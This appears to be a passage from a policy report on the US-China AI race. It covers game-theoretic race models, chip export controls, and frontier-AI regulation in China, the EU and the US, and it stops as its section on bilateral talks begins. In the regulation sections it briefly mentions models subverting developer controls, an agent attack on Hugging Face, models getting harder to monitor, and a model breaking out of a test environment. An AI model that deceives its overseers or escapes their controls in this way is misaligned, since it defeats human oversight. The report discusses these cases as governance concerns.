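In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a hated rival. Later work drops that limit. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. A and B are the values of coming first and second, and x is the chance that a slow country beats a fast one. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. With the values from the worked example (A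 = 10, B = 4, x = 20%), that happens when c is below 1.8. When c is above 1.8, mutual restraint is stable, but so is a mutual race.

In the RAND model, restraint is never the best response to a rival that races, however bad the disaster, because a second racer adds no danger. The worked example gives a different result at D = −10 only because the second racer adds ten percentage points of risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a more pessimistic argument, that disaster harms both sides equally and so cancels out when each decides whether to move first. This is right if the danger is the same whether a state leads or follows, but wrong if the state's own restraint makes disaster less likely. A government convinced that its rival will build the dangerous system anyway may well think its own restraint achieves nothing.

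Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, asked how bad losing control of a superintelligent system would have to be for states to stop racing. They assumed that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing none. For two equally matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about what success requires, the paper's formulas imply that pausing makes sense for one state if the other pauses, once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the other state races, the threshold rises to about 8.9 times.

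They also found that, unlike in the symmetrical worked example, a leader confident of winning may pause for fear of catastrophe while the laggard sees a chance to win and races. Two of the authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, reaches a simpler rule. If both sides pause, nobody builds the system and nothing is gained or lost. Breaking the pause is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below W/(W + |D|), where W is the value of winning and |D| is the harm from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to make restraint stable. The harm from losing isn't in the formula, because nobody loses during a complete pause. It does matter in the worked example, where holding back only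 slows the race. So an agreement that stops development might be more stable than one that slows it, though both sides would have to give up more.

One reader of the essay objected that leaders don't calculate like this. An ageing ruler who thinks superintelligence could extend his life may accept a risk that his citizens would refuse.

Other critics of racing think its supporters have overlooked some of its dangers. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, a race for it would also raise the risk of war between great powers. They call this a trust dilemma, which is much like the game at D = −5. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, adds that racing makes a rival more likely to race, so a state that starts early partly creates the threat it fears.

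### What two-player games leave out

The companies that build the systems also race each other. In Gan's model, three competing companies get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months. By moving faster, each company improves its own chance of the commercial prize but bears only part of the danger it creates. If one company slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, so this achieves much less than a rule for all. The numbers come from an illustrative scenario, but the mechanism suggests that a country can be racing without its government having decided to.

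A government doesn't act as a single player either. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting of the Commerce Department's November chip rule. Days earlier, the treasury secretary had publicly accused Commerce of acting too late against a company suspected of diverting chips to China. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), Trump suggested that Commerce may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Elections add to the pressure. After the Democrats made gains in the midterms, an analyst told NDTV that the party was signalling a push for stricter chip controls once the new Congress takes office in January.

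Third countries can also upset a bargain between the United States and China. Taiwan makes Nvidia's chips, Dutch and Japanese firms supply chipmaking machines, and Malaysia houses data centres that serve Chinese customers. In the 2013 model, adding teams to the race usually increases the danger. A pause by the United States and China might give other countries time to catch up.

Finally, states gain from AI long before anyone wins the race. Abraham and colleagues extended their model to many rounds, in which countries earn returns until advanced AI arrives. Restraint is harder to sustain if racing brings higher returns during these rounds. But it can last even when the final prize is tempting if the careful pace earns more, for instance because customers prefer reliable products. They also consider the possibility that the country in second place may do better by copying the leader, which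 would remove much of the reason to race.

Repeated interaction between states also helps, because a state that cheats now can expect punishment later. But this threat weakens as the race nears its end, since the winner may no longer have to fear punishment.

### The chip controls

Washington's main way of staying ahead is its control over chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department's export bureau, BIS, says the aim is to limit China's ability to buy such chips and to make its own chips that are critical for military advantage. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips rely on, and on more chipmaking equipment, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). By autumn 2026, exporters needed a licence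 to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

Washington has made one large exception, for Nvidia's H200. The chip is two generations behind the company's leading Rubin line but almost six times as powerful as the H20, which Nvidia could previously sell to China, according to an Institute for Progress estimate in Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia's H200 Chip to China*. Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, and in January BIS began considering applications case by case. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half of what American customers received, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test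 the chips, and a 25% tariff applied as they passed through the country.

The US Commerce Department approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Beijing then hesitated, because it wants its companies to use domestic chips and reportedly feared that American ones might contain hidden weaknesses. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

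Chinese companies could still rent chips they couldn't buy. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel called ByteDance a top customer of American cloud companies. He said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese firms.

The rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026 is meant to stop this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains its main parts:

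- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit covers linked data centres together and also applies to companies from other countries under American arms embargoes.
- Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to get a licence.
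- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence, unless the recipient is an American-headquartered company that meets monthly reporting requirements.
- The rule formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had sorted countries into tiers and which BIS had not enforced.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure BIS uses to compare chips. That is the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If 750 H100s ran for three months at 40% of their top speed, they would perform roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a tenth of the number estimated for GPT-4, so the rule covers projects well below the frontier. BIS will consider applications case by case, though, and has exempted computing used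 only for commercial recommender systems.

### Does an American lead make an agreement easier?

Supporters of the controls argue that a lead gives a developer time for safety, because a developer with a rival close behind can't spend months on extra testing. They think computing power is where the lead should be defended. Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* calls access to the best chips America's "one true advantage", since China has the researchers and generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States.

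The 2013 model supports them up to a point. If all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is enmity. A longer lead therefore makes the leader more careful, but controls that lengthen the lead can still reduce safety if they raise enmity enough. For example, a lead of 0.4 with an enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 0.8. If controls increase the lead to 0.6 but raise the enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.6.

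A lead could also help both sides keep an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets most of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these remain as the gap closes. It would therefore need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, which gives the leader time to discover cheating and respond. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, and after two years a secret project could catch up in under six months.

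In Gan's example, voluntary cooperation remains possible for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This suggests chip controls could make a pause safer once both sides had accepted one. But the example takes each country's interests as given, so it doesn't show whether Beijing would accept a pause that kept China in second place.

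Opponents think controls make such acceptance less likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on essential safety research. Controls also push China to build its own chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms stepped up this work after the first bans in 2022, and that American officials hoped managed H200 sales would slow it. If China succeeds, Washington will lose its leverage over Chinese computing power. Verification could also become harder, because inspectors can more easily track chips that come from a few known suppliers. For that reason, *The Closing Window* argues that governments should keep the supply chain concentrated, though it also says restraint will need a minimum of trust between the major powers.

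Events since late 2025 don't fit either argument neatly. When Washington relaxed the H200 ban, Beijing was suspicious of the chips and kept most of them out, so easing controls did not by itself create trust. When Washington tightened the rules on 16 November, Beijing threatened countermeasures but still received Trump in Shenzhen three days later. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, China used its account of the meeting to call for more coordination on AI risks and did not mention the chip rules. Controls have evidently not stopped the two governments from talking about safety. But talks require little of either government, and Beijing might be far less willing to let inspectors into its data centres while Washington was trying to limit its access to chips.

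In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a strategy that depends less on who leads the race. The United States would become more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it.

### What officials say, and what China is racing for

Trump opposes slowing down because he fears that China would pull ahead, and even officials who defend chip sales to China argue that the sales help America compete. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told Reuters in January that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

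Chinese officials say less about speed. After the Shenzhen meeting, Beijing called for AI to remain under human control, but a government can want that and still develop the technology as fast as possible. Chinese analysts also do not expect the competition to end soon. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told NDTV that the summit would not change America's decision to compete, and that "we need not harbor excessive illusions".

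Americans who believe that China is racing for superintelligence often cite Alibaba. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues describe how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used this roadmap to argue against a one-sided moratorium. Z.ai's plan for a self-training model is similar evidence. But these are company plans, and Beijing may have other priorities. Abraham and colleagues note evidence that the United States may be concentrating on building the most advanced models, while China may care more about spreading them through its economy.

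Beijing's treatment of the H200 also suggests that it values independence from American suppliers more than speed. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the contest within a year or two would be unlikely to leave 600,000 useful chips in Hong Kong to protect its own chipmakers, but one preparing for a long competition might. Fear of hidden weaknesses in the chips or hope of bargaining for better ones could also explain the decision, so this evidence is only suggestive.

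If China mainly wants to use AI widely, it would lose less by coming second in the race to build AI, and it would have less reason to race. It might also see less danger in the most advanced systems, and so less reason to accept limits on them. But if American officials wrongly assume that China is racing for superintelligence and race in response, Beijing may conclude that it has to join in.

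## How China, the United States and the European Union regulate frontier models

Rival governments have each already decided what to require of AI developers on their own territory. A government can easily promise other countries that its companies will follow those rules, but any further commitment needs a new law or the companies' voluntary cooperation.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue wants to offer a new chatbot model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to the public in Shanghai, Frankfurt and San Francisco in January 2027. No real company could do quite this, because the strongest American models aren't available in China, but each regime would impose different requirements on the developer at different times.

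### China: approval before launch

A developer in Shanghai needs approval before the public can use its model. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued its Interim Measures on generative AI in 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that these measures require providers to register any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and to pass a security assessment. A general chatbot easily meets that description.

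The developer first files documents on its training data, how people labelled the data, and how it will monitor the service. It then tests the model for 31 risks under a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The test needs at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers that reviewers sample must be acceptable. The developer also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them. The model may refuse no more than 5% of another 500 questions that it should answer, including questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse all questions about politics.

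The first group of risks covers violations of "core socialist values", from inciting the overthrow of the state to spreading pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, unfair commercial practices, individual rights and unreliable answers. The standard does not include tests for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. A February 2024 version told developers to watch for long-term risks, including AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that a later draft no longer mentioned such weapons.

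Since September 2025 the developer must also label what the model produces. AI-generated pictures and recordings must carry a notice that users can see or hear, and the file's metadata must identify the provider. If the chatbot plays a friend or partner, rules on human-like services that took effect on 15 July 2026 also apply. The December 2025 draft of those rules required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, to step in when someone became dependent or spoke of suicide, and to carry out a security assessment once a service had a million registered users.

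After launch, the developer must report larger network-security incidents to the provincial regulator within four hours. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious failures to stop banned content. The regulator can also suspend the service, which would cost a company of this size far more than the fine. The amendment added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks but set no test or threshold for them.

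China deals with loss of control mainly through guidance. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency team published in September 2025, adds "prevent loss of control" to its principles and calls for a wider consensus on handling the problem together. The document also uses "loss of control" in a second sense. In the passage on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", it means people getting hold of dangerous knowledge, not an AI system escaping its operators.

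Chinese officials can act on such a danger without a statute. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. The emergency team warned that it might misread an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators soon restricted its use at state-owned firms and government agencies. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

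### The European Union: duties that begin during training

In Frankfurt, the developer needs no approval, but its duties start earlier. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and our model took 20 times as much. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that it will exceed this threshold, which may be months before the model is finished.

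It must then test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; protect the weights from theft; and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights does not exempt a model of this size. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the EU has not postponed them, though it has postponed much of the rest of the Act. For example, the requirement that users of certain high-risk systems assess the effects on fundamental rights now applies from 2 December 2027.

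Most developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025. Companies that don't sign the code must show compliance in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

The code lists four severe risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Each signatory writes a safety framework that divides each risk into tiers according to what models can do. At least one tier must describe capabilities that no current model has, and the company must estimate when its models will reach that tier. Before releasing a model, the company sends the Commission's AI Office a report on it.

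After release, a signatory has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties. It can demand documents, run its own tests on the model, order the developer to withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for our developer is therefore $300 million.

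The Commission has begun by asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since, and also about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil-society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

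A threshold based on compute also leaves gaps. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about half the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU does not presume that the model poses systemic risk. Yet it is far more capable than GPT-4, which exceeded the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model based on its capabilities, but it must first become aware of the model.

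### The United States: state laws and federal promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and puts most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that they must also publish a report on each new model before or at release.

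The developer decides for itself which capabilities are too dangerous and what to do about them. If it later weakens its framework, it only has to publish the change and the reasons for it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to collect evidence for later policy, since acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people unprotected. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

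The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risks from using the model internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, while the EU can fine the same developer up to 300 times as much.

The definition of a critical incident is narrow. Loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone, and deception counts if a model subverts its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report the attack as a loss of control. Whether the attack counted as deception would depend on how one interprets the agents' conduct. The EU's code requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity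 breach even if nobody is hurt.

New York and Illinois have followed California's model, with laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. New York requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and raises the maximum penalty for repeat violations to $3 million. Illinois has the same penalty and deadline, but shortens the deadline to 24 hours when life is at risk, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). From 2028, Illinois will also require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York has such a requirement. California has since passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors.

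The United States has no general federal statute covering frontier models. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked a Biden order that had required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that set up a voluntary pre-release review of the most capable models. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes this as a return to where he started. Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order.

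On 29 September six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for attempts to get into other people's systems. An internal team and an outside auditor are each to check that the monitoring works, and a committee of independent directors is to oversee both. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the accord says only that legislation may make sense "over time". The accord has no enforcement mechanism, but Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

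The signatories have since accepted some dates. After a White House meeting on 3 December, the administration announced that each company would hire its auditor by the end of the month and adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by that January date. None of this applies to our developer if it hasn't signed.

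The federal government can still act forcefully. In June it used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, then lifted the order after negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, see this as part of a habit of using laws written for other purposes. They cite two legal scholars who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. It also gives foreign governments little basis for planning, because nobody can tell in advance when Washington will intervene.

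Congress may fill the gap. It is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk management and outside evaluation, and other bipartisan bills that would let officials suspend dangerous systems. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Trump can still veto bills, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think the states may move faster. Trump has also said that he opposes "globalist" regulation of AI, so he is more likely to accept an arrangement with Beijing that he can present as a bilateral deal than common rules under an international body.

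### Britain, and the regimes side by side

The United Kingdom places almost no requirements on developers that are specific to frontier models. It has no statute on them, although the government elected in 2024 promised one. The AI Security Institute may ask to test a model before release, but the developer may decline. Data protection and online safety laws apply as they do to other digital services. Other governments would probably find the institute's test results the easiest to accept.

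| | China | EU | California | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | services open to the public | models above 10²⁵ FLOP | developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP | companies that volunteer |
| Before release | content tests, filing, approval | notice, risk assessment, report to the AI Office | published framework and model report | optional cyber review |
| Tests for severe risks | recommended | required | developer sets its own and must follow them | promised by six companies |
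| Incident reports | 4 hours for larger network incidents | from 2 days, under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours | none required |
| Highest fine | 10 million yuan | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | none |

### What companies publish about severe risks

California and the EU both based their rules on frontier safety policies, which companies had already invented. In these policies, a developer lists dangerous capabilities, says how it will test for them and commits in advance to safeguards for each level of capability. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025.

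Twenty companies made safety commitments around the Seoul summit in May 2024, promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish their frameworks. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, found that eight of them had not done so. These were all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) and five companies from other countries.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also signed domestic commitments under a state-backed industry alliance to test models before release and throughout their life. A revised version in July 2025 added the misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and had five new signatories. But a Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published any risk evaluation results. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication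 but did not publish the results. More recently, The Indian Express reported an analysis in which only 3.6% of Chinese model releases came with published safety tests.

The fullest Chinese equivalent of a Western policy is a framework that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published with Concordia in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release, with thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, has also moved closer to Western testing. In November 2025 it examined 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen and rated two high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without training could get complete attack code from the models.

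Western companies publish more, but they can weaken their commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, saying that one company could not solve the problem alone. METR's policy director feared that without clear thresholds, risk would rise gradually and no one would feel obliged to stop at any point. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt the value of a published policy that the company can rewrite. These policies do have some legal force, because since January 2026 California has been able to punish a company for breaking its own policy, though not for choosing a weaker one.

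Zhang and colleagues propose that China make such policies a condition of filing. A provider would name several capability thresholds beyond its current model and say what it would do at each, and the regulator would add tests for catastrophic risks to the existing 31. This would probably be easier to adopt in China than in the United States. China's regulator already decides which services may launch, and a standards committee can revise the tests without waiting for the national AI law that the State Council has promised since 2023.

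### Where the official documents overlap

Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, by governments, companies and scholars, in the original languages. They sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each addressed and graded how far the two countries agreed.

| Overlap | Risks | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | too little information for users; poor reliability | using AI to improve safety; consulting companies and experts |
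| Moderate | robustness; bias; opaque models; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; registration; watermarks |
| Weak | privacy | risk assessments; disclosure; liability |

California and the EU now rely most on risk assessment and disclosure, two of the policies in the bottom row. The study is partly out of date, though, so this may be less discouraging than it looks. The team collected its documents in April 2024, and China's Framework 2.0, which addresses loss of control, came out more than a year later. The study also leaves out state laws, and its American material relies heavily on the Biden order that Trump revoked. China has probably narrowed its side of the gap. US federal policy became much weaker and then partly recovered, while the states did more.

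The study is more useful for explaining why countries can agree in words but differ in practice. China and the United States both worried about chemical weapons and wanted evaluations. The Chinese institute's benchmark put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography, and checked whether the model would produce forbidden text. The Biden order called for assessing how much AI would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet. A model could pass the first test by refusing to answer and still fail the second once somebody removed its safeguards, which anyone can do with open weights.

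### Which differences stand in the way

Censorship need not prevent an agreement, though it looks like the biggest obstacle. An agreement on biological weapons or runaway agents can let each government decide what a chatbot may say about its leaders, as OpenAI's founders suggested in 2023. Censorship becomes a problem if the agreement uses broad terms such as "harmful content" or "AI security", which Beijing could later cite to demand that foreign developers suppress criticism. Negotiators can avoid this by listing the specific dangers the agreement covers.

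China and the US federal government both rely on non-binding rules for catastrophic risks, China on a framework and the US on an accord. The binding duties come from the EU and three American states, none of which can sign an arms control agreement. The choice between binding and voluntary rules therefore doesn't separate China from the West either. Neither Trump nor Xi could accuse the other of having softer rules on this point, but neither could promise much based on existing law. China also has reason to wonder how long an American commitment would last, because Trump abolished one federal review and created another within 17 months.

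Secrecy is harder to deal with. Chinese filings are not public, and much of what Western regulators receive is also confidential. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law and told officials to consider trade secrets and national security before sharing the reports, even with the federal government. There is good reason for this, since a report on how a model broke out of its test environment might help someone repeat it, but it also keeps Chinese regulators from learning from the reports. From 2027 California will publish anonymized annual summaries, which would be the simplest measure for other governments to copy.

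The most serious mismatch is in what the rules cover. China regulates services that the public can use, the EU regulates models, and California regulates developers. A Chinese company can train a model and use it internally for months without filing anything under the Interim Measures. The California and Illinois rules cover internal use, and the White House accord covers training as well. If an unreleased model in a Chinese laboratory caused an accident like the Hugging Face attack, the regulator would get no advance warning from the filing system, although the victim might report the accident. An agreement on loss of control would therefore require China to extend its rules to work inside laboratories, while an agreement on chatbots would not.

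Differences in thresholds and fines matter much less. Governments can easily agree on a threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and they can sign the same commitment while setting their own penalties for violations.

### Could a test passed in one country count in another?

Governments often accept foreign test results without adopting foreign rules. Under a 1998 agreement, European laboratories can certify telecoms equipment against American requirements, and vice versa. No such arrangement exists for frontier AI. The AI Act allows foreign bodies to certify high-risk systems if their country has an agreement with the EU, but frontier models don't need a certificate. California may accept reports made under a suitable federal rule in place of those required by its own rules, but it has no similar clause for foreign rules.

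A developer covered by both EU and American state rules could reuse much of its work, because both ask for a framework with capability thresholds, tests and safeguards. One carefully written document could meet both requirements, though the developer would still have to file separately and meet different deadlines.

Chinese approval would count for little in the EU, because the 31 risks it covers leave out the dangers that the EU's code puts first. The approval also applies to a service, including the filters around the model, and if the developer releases the weights, people abroad get the model without those filters. A European safety report would be equally unhelpful in China, because it wouldn't cover separatism, which concerns the Chinese regulator. Even tests for bias don't transfer well. Baichuan, a Chinese developer, has acknowledged that its models may not account for biases that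 matter outside China.

Tests of hacking skill and biological knowledge are better candidates, because a working exploit is the same in any country. The Shanghai framework already prescribes two American-made biology benchmarks, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, so a European regulator could interpret its results directly. But both benchmarks are public, and they measure what a model knows more than how much it could help someone in practice. For two governments to rely on the same result, they would need private questions, an agreed protocol, the same version of the model and a separate run with the safeguards off. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss directly how to test for capabilities that bear on national security. Separate talks, perhaps in the International Organization for Standardization, would set technical standards for commercial product safety. Those standards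 would probably be easier to agree on but would do little about the dangers that make an agreement urgent.

Someone trustworthy also has to run the tests, and Western governments have not yet solved this among themselves. The EU depends largely on what developers report. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, and California is only starting to decide who qualifies as an auditor. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects Congress to ask whether recent changes in leadership and staff have affected the independence of CAISI, the US federal testing centre now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Once regulators agree on what makes an evaluator competent and independent, they could accept reports from any laboratory that qualifies. A Chinese laboratory could then apply on the same terms, provided export law allowed an American developer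 to show it the model.

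## The talks and the incident channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in May 2024. Since then both governments have put two results in writing: their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, and an agreement to hold regular talks and set up an incident channel. Other results come from one side only, including a pledge about military decisions that the US treasury secretary described on television. An incident channel requires little of either government, since officials can pass on a warning without a new law or treaty, but it is useless unless they know what to report and someone answers.

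### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi had agreed to hold them. Two technology officials, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American delegation. Beijing chose Yang Tao, the Foreign Ministry's head of North American affairs, to lead its side, which suggests that it saw AI as one more issue in its relations with Washington. The two sides issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on their industry. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

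On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published summaries of the meeting. The United States had already made the same commitment with Britain and France in 2022, so China's commitment was the new part. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so both countries remain free to use AI in the early-warning systems that detect incoming missiles. A false alarm from those systems could mislead the person making the decision.

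### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit by an American president in nine years. He and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two readouts and found that the governments meant different things by the phrase, with Washington promoting a set of deals and Beijing a doctrine.

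AI was a minor subject in the published results. The White House wrote mostly about economic ties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). The White House also claimed agreement on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* notes that the Chinese readout called for better use of communication channels, including military ones. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Shanghai, is more hopeful and credits the meeting with making the two countries' handling of AI more pragmatic.

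### New York, 20 September

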